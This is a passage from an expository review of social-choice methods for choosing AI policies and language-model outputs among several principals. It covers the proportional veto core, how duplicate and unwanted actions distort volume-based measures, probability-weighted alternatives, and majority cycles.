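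Alamdari and colleagues did not test the proportional veto core. Their evidence for it is a proof that it exists and that a program can find it. Each rule they did test took under ten minutes to run, after up to two hours of sampling, and they say that handling more than thousands of states, actions or principals will require better algorithms. They also expect that principals could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as under almost any voting rule, though this would be harder if the developer inferred rewards from behaviour.

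### Duplicate and unwanted actions

The volume of a set of policies depends on how someone lists the actions. Suppose the system can carry out action 1 in two ways that differ only in wording, and principal 1 doesn't mind which. With four actions the policies form a tetrahedron, and about 74 per cent of its volume gives the two versions of action 1 a combined probability above a third. Principal 1 alone can now block the policy that gives the three original actions equal probabilities. In the new proportional veto core, action 1 gets a total probability between 0.387 and 0.693, although nobody's opinion has changed. Quantile fairness has the same problem, since the policy with the highest quantile now gives action 1 about 53 per cent instead of a third.

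Actions that nobody wants weaken the proportional veto in a different way. Suppose there are 1,000 actions and each of three principals wants a different one. By volume, almost all policies spend nearly all their time on the other 997 actions, so the principals use up their vetoes on policies that no one would have proposed. A single principal can block only policies that give their action less than 0.04 per cent, and two principals can block only those that give their two actions less than 0.11 per cent combined. A policy that gives one principal's action 99.8 per cent and the other two 0.1 per cent each is therefore in the proportional veto core. This looks like a serious weakness when the core is applied to language models, which can produce any amount of gibberish.

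Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that duplicates are common in this setting because a language model tends to phrase the same answer in many ways. Ordinary reward learning is sensitive to how many versions appear among the candidates. One remedy weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates split one weight among them. But somebody has to decide which responses count as close, and any bias in that decision carries over to the result.

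Chaudhury and colleagues note that their definition works with any finite measure, so the theory doesn't require volume. They couldn't measure the space of all neural networks in their experiments, so they counted candidates that their algorithm had generated near a standard model by moving in directions that improved it for each participant. In one test with 100 participants, every participant preferred the model that the new method chose to at least 95 per cent of the candidates, compared with 88 per cent for the standard method. This is a good result, but it covers only candidates that their own algorithm generated.

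### Other ways to count

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) choose the measure explicitly. Their options are all the statements a group might adopt. They weight each set of statements by the probability that a language model would produce one of them, so gibberish gets almost no weight.

Chooi and colleagues also defend counting duplicates. Suppose the model produces a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and a text insulting a minority once. A voting rule that ignores duplicates treats this as a contest between two options, and a slight majority can choose the insult. If the summary has 99 per cent of the weight, any minority of more than about 1 per cent can block the insult. The drawback is that whoever trains the model influences how much each group can block. Chooi and colleagues say the model's output distribution has to be broadly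 acceptable to the voters. One way they suggest to achieve this is to have the model write on behalf of randomly chosen voters.

Their procedure draws a sample of statements and then repeatedly asks a random voter to strike out the worst one left. The sample size depends on the margin ε, not on the population size. For a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives a sample of nearly 11,000 statements, but a related method did well with 20 voters and 20 statements in tests with simulated voters. On each of six political topics, its choices needed an average margin of at most 0.0014 to count as unblocked. On abortion, plurality voting needed 0.087, worse than the 0.061 for a random choice. These tests measure how close each choice comes to the proportional veto core, so they show that a small sample is enough to find the core, not that people would be happier with the result.

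The margin can be necessary. If there are infinitely many statements and everyone prefers each one to all those before it, the whole group blocks every statement in favour of the next.

In elections with a finite list of candidates, the weights can also come from the votes. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) compares weighting schemes by how large the winner's total distance from the voters can be, relative to the smallest total for any candidate. If first-place votes set the weights, the worst case is three times the minimum, and no deterministic rule based on rankings can guarantee less. With equal weights, as in Moulin's version, the worst case for ten candidates is 19 times the minimum. Counting each voter's top few choices gives a worst case between these two, and counting more choices protects minorities more.

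Under first-place weights, a candidate can survive even if every voter ranks some other candidate above it. Rossi fixes this by adding a tiny weight to every candidate. But the approach doesn't suit policies that mix actions. In the triangle, a third of the weight would go to each corner, no two principals would agree on any corner, and no group could block anything.

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) study policies that write a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their version of the core does not require measuring the options. A group with a share *s* of the principals objects if it could do better for its members by controlling only that share of the probability. The policy with the highest product of expected returns is always in this core. For the three principals, this policy assigns equal probabilities,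 and duplicate or unwanted actions make no difference.

The drawback is that the result depends on where each principal's zero lies. If principal 1's rewards were 2 for action 1 and 1 for each of the others, principal 1 would rank all policies as before, but the policy with the highest product would choose actions 2 and 3 with probability one half each. Blair and Larson use the probability that a personalised language model assigns to a text as the return, which supplies a zero but may be a poor measure of how much a person likes the text. Finding the best policy also requires listing every possible text, and the example in which they check for objections has only 81 texts.

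### A majority that wants something else

A policy in the proportional veto core can lose a majority vote to another policy in the core. Principals 1 and 2 prefer (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to equal probabilities. Principals 1 and 3 prefer (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), principals 2 and 3 prefer (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and principals 1 and 2 prefer (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which completes a cycle. All these policies lie inside the hexagon, so a board that used vetoes to draw up a shortlist and then chose from it by majority would still face majority cycles, although an agenda setter could no longer lead it to the extremes.

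The proportional veto core is thus stable only if the principals accept the veto procedure and don't hold majority votes afterwards. If a majority can change the procedure, two principals who feel held back could vote to abolish the vetoes. Requiring unanimity to change it would prevent this, but one principal could then refuse to correct a list of actions that happened to count their favourite twice.
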